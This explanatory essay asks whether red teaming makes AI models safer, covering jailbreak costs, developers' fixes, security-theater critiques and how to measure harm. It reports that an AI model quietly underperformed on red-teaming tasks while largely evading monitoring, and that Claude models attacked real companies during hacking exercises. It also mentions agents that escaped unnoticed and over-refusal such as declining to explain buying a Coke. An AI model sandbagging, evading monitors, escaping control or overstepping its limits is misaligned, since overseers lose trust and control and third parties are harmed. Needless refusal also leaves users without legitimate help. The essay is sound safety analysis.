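Whether a model suspects it is being tested matters more for some kinds of red teaming than for others. A tester who asks for a nerve agent recipe looks like an attacker, so a model that refuses her because it suspects a test would probably also refuse a terrorist who used the same words. The problem is more serious when testers want to know how an agent behaves if it thinks nobody is checking. A model may also take risks because it thinks a situation is unreal, as Claude models did when they attacked real companies during hacking exercises.

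Tests that make a model look worse than it is cause problems too. Developers may spend months correcting behaviour that customers would rarely encounter, or add restrictions that make the product less useful.

Another difficulty is that an AI model used as a tester may deliberately underperform. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported that it had searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its tests and found no model reasoning about deliberately underperforming, although a few had noticed they were being tested and acted differently. Less than a year later, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had quietly underperformed on safety research tasks, including red teaming. OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed this, according to Kovacs (2026) in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*.

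If a developer has a model like Astra attack a new chatbot and every attack fails, the chatbot may be secure or the attacker may not have tried very hard. The developer could check by planting ten known weaknesses in a copy of the chatbot. An attacker that found only two would not be much use, whatever the reason. Finding all ten would be encouraging, though the model might recognise this exercise as a test too.

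### Do developers fix what red teams find?

An engineer can confirm some repairs in minutes. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how Microsoft's red team found outdated software in a video application, and the product team updated it and isolated it from the network.

Fixes to a model's behaviour are much harder to judge from outside. In the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, developers often gave few details about their changes and had no standard way to report whether those changes worked. Outsiders often could not tell whether the developer had dealt with a risk properly.

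The US restricted access to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak that Anthropic has since addressed, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. The restrictions barred only non-US citizens, but Anthropic could not separate those users from the rest, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access resumed the next day.

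So a developer can deal with a serious jailbreak in under three weeks when its main product is off the market. But in this case, the testing before launch either missed the jailbreak or did not lead to an adequate fix. Few flaws create this much pressure, so developers may not fix most of them as quickly.

New models can also be more resistant to old attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed a collection of successful attacks from their competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison probably overstates the improvement, because participants had been able to tailor their attacks to the older model but not to the newer one. The results also do not show whether Google fixed particular weaknesses or trained a more robust model.

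Developers do not always adopt defences that their competitors already use. The research organisation FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard for safeguards that includes only measures developers already use in their products. The standard would be largely unnecessary if every developer used all of them.

### Has it become harder to defeat safeguards?

Red teaming has made the best-defended models safer on the best-defended subjects. The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that made the earlier system answer questions about biological misuse. Doing the same with the later system required a new jailbreak and took more than seven hours, about 40 times the effort. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than an expert.

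The comparison covers only two systems, and progress elsewhere has been uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), also about AISI's work, reports that it took five hours to get help with biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful material. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

The differences between companies were still large in 2026. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published on 29 July, FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions. It estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks:

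| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | No universal jailbreak found below an estimated $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No universal jailbreak found below an estimated $14,000 |
| Grok 4.5 | Broke for under $300 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Broke for under $300 |

FAR.AI used about 1,500 attacks, assembled mostly from publicly available ones. Its head, Adam Gleave, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately easier than it could have been, because it left out attackers who adjust their approach after each refusal. The $14,000 figure therefore may not hold against such an attacker. The results for the two weaker models are more worrying, since an attacker could break them without adapting.

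More capable models are not automatically more secure. In data from the 2025 competition, general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The UK AI Security Institute and Davies both attribute the gains in security mainly to companies' work on their defences, including safety training, extra monitoring, and faster discovery and repair of universal jailbreaks.

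Red teaming is clearly part of the work of making AI systems safer, but nobody has measured how much it contributes. A company that hires more testers usually builds better filters at the same time, and the filters might have stopped most of the attacks without the extra testing. But engineers probably couldn't have built and tuned the filters without somebody attacking them, so it may not be possible to separate the effect of the testing from that of the filters.

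### Is it "security theater"?

Security theater means measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. Feffer and colleagues do not apply the phrase to all red teaming. They accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private, along with other methods. But they object to presenting it to regulators and the public as an answer to every risk, when the term covers so many different activities that a promise to do red teaming means little.

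A typical red teaming exercise may not cover the risks that matter. Crowdworkers and volunteers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some testers with limited time kept returning to subjects where harmful answers were easy to get. Risks that take longer to investigate could go untested. Employees' conflicting interests may also keep them from ever recommending that a release be cancelled.

Of the 104 red-teaming papers that Feffer and colleagues classified, 69 dealt only with harms that people disagree about, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that almost everyone rejects, such as leaks of private data. Attempts to prevent the disputed harms have sometimes made models so cautious that they refused to explain how to buy a can of Coke. A developer that rewards its testers for every answer whose harmfulness is disputed could end up with a chatbot that is more annoying and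 hardly any safer.

Microsoft's practitioners reply that critics should not expect red teaming to make a system unbreakable. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will make it do so. Security teams therefore try to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain, by repeatedly attacking the system themselves and fixing the weaknesses they find. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare some of today's attacks on AI to buffer overflows, a type of memory error that was a major security problem in the early 2000s. Engineers never eliminated these errors, but better defences now largely contain them.

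A fraudster who expects to make $500 from a scam will not spend $14,000 on a jailbreak, so a safeguard that costs this much to defeat protects his victims even though it is breakable. A criminal gang that expects a $1 million ransom may be willing to pay that much. The practitioners' argument is therefore strongest for common, low-value crime and weakest for the rare attacks that worry governments most.

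Attackers can also choose the cheapest model that will do the job. If Grok 4.5 can give an attacker the same help for $300, Fable 5's stronger defences may only send him to a competitor. Defences do more good when the well-defended model is also the most capable, because attackers must then accept worse help or wait. The UK AI Security Institute argues that this delay gives society time to prepare before dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available.

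None of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied led a developer to withhold a model. This part of the critics' case has become weaker since 2024, because Anthropic's delay with Mythos Preview shows that test results can affect a release, although one prominent case does not show that they usually do.

On balance, the criticism applies much more to public promises than to red teaming itself. If the purpose of red teaming is to make attacks harder, developers should report how much harder they have become. Customers can judge the improvement if a developer reports that experts needed seven hours to defeat a safeguard, compared with 10 minutes for the previous version.

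### Does harm in use fall?

No published study appears to show that AI systems with more red teaming cause less harm in use than similar systems with less. Red teaming may still reduce harm. Finding and fixing a dangerous flaw plausibly prevents some injuries, frauds or break-ins, but nobody knows how many.

A fair comparison between developers that red team and those that don't would be difficult, because nearly all leading developers do some red teaming. Companies that do more of it probably also have better filters, larger security teams and different customers. The most severe harms are so rare that a developer could have very poor safeguards for years without anyone using its model to make a biological weapon.

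CNAS (2026), a US national security think tank, warns that developers may also lack the monitoring to notice when a model is doing real damage. It gives the example of OpenAI, which apparently did not know that its agents had escaped. A company that cannot count incidents reliably cannot tell whether red teaming has reduced them. If it improves its monitoring at the same time as its testing, recorded incidents might even rise.

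Schwartz and colleagues list evaluating how effective red teaming is among the problems that still need work. They suggest building on measures from information security, such as how long an organisation takes to detect and recover from an incident. They also recommend combining red teaming with field tests that last days or weeks, to find out whether the weaknesses testers exploit also cause trouble in regular use.

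Developers could start by measuring common, less serious harms. Suppose a bank's red team finds that its chatbot reveals customers' balances. The bank could estimate how often this happens before and after the repair by checking a large random sample of real conversations. A drop from 30 leaked balances per million conversations to 6 would be good evidence that the flaw now affects fewer people. To find out whether customers also lost less money, the bank would need its fraud records, because fraudsters might have switched to another trick.

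For a minor flaw, a developer could go further and release the fix to a randomly chosen half of its users first. If complaints fell only in that half, the fix would be the most likely reason. Companies often release new features this way. This method cannot settle the question for the most serious risks, because it would be unethical to leave half the users with a chatbot that encourages suicide, or to leave a known route to a nerve agent open, for the sake of an experiment.

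Any full count would also have to include the damage done by testing, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.
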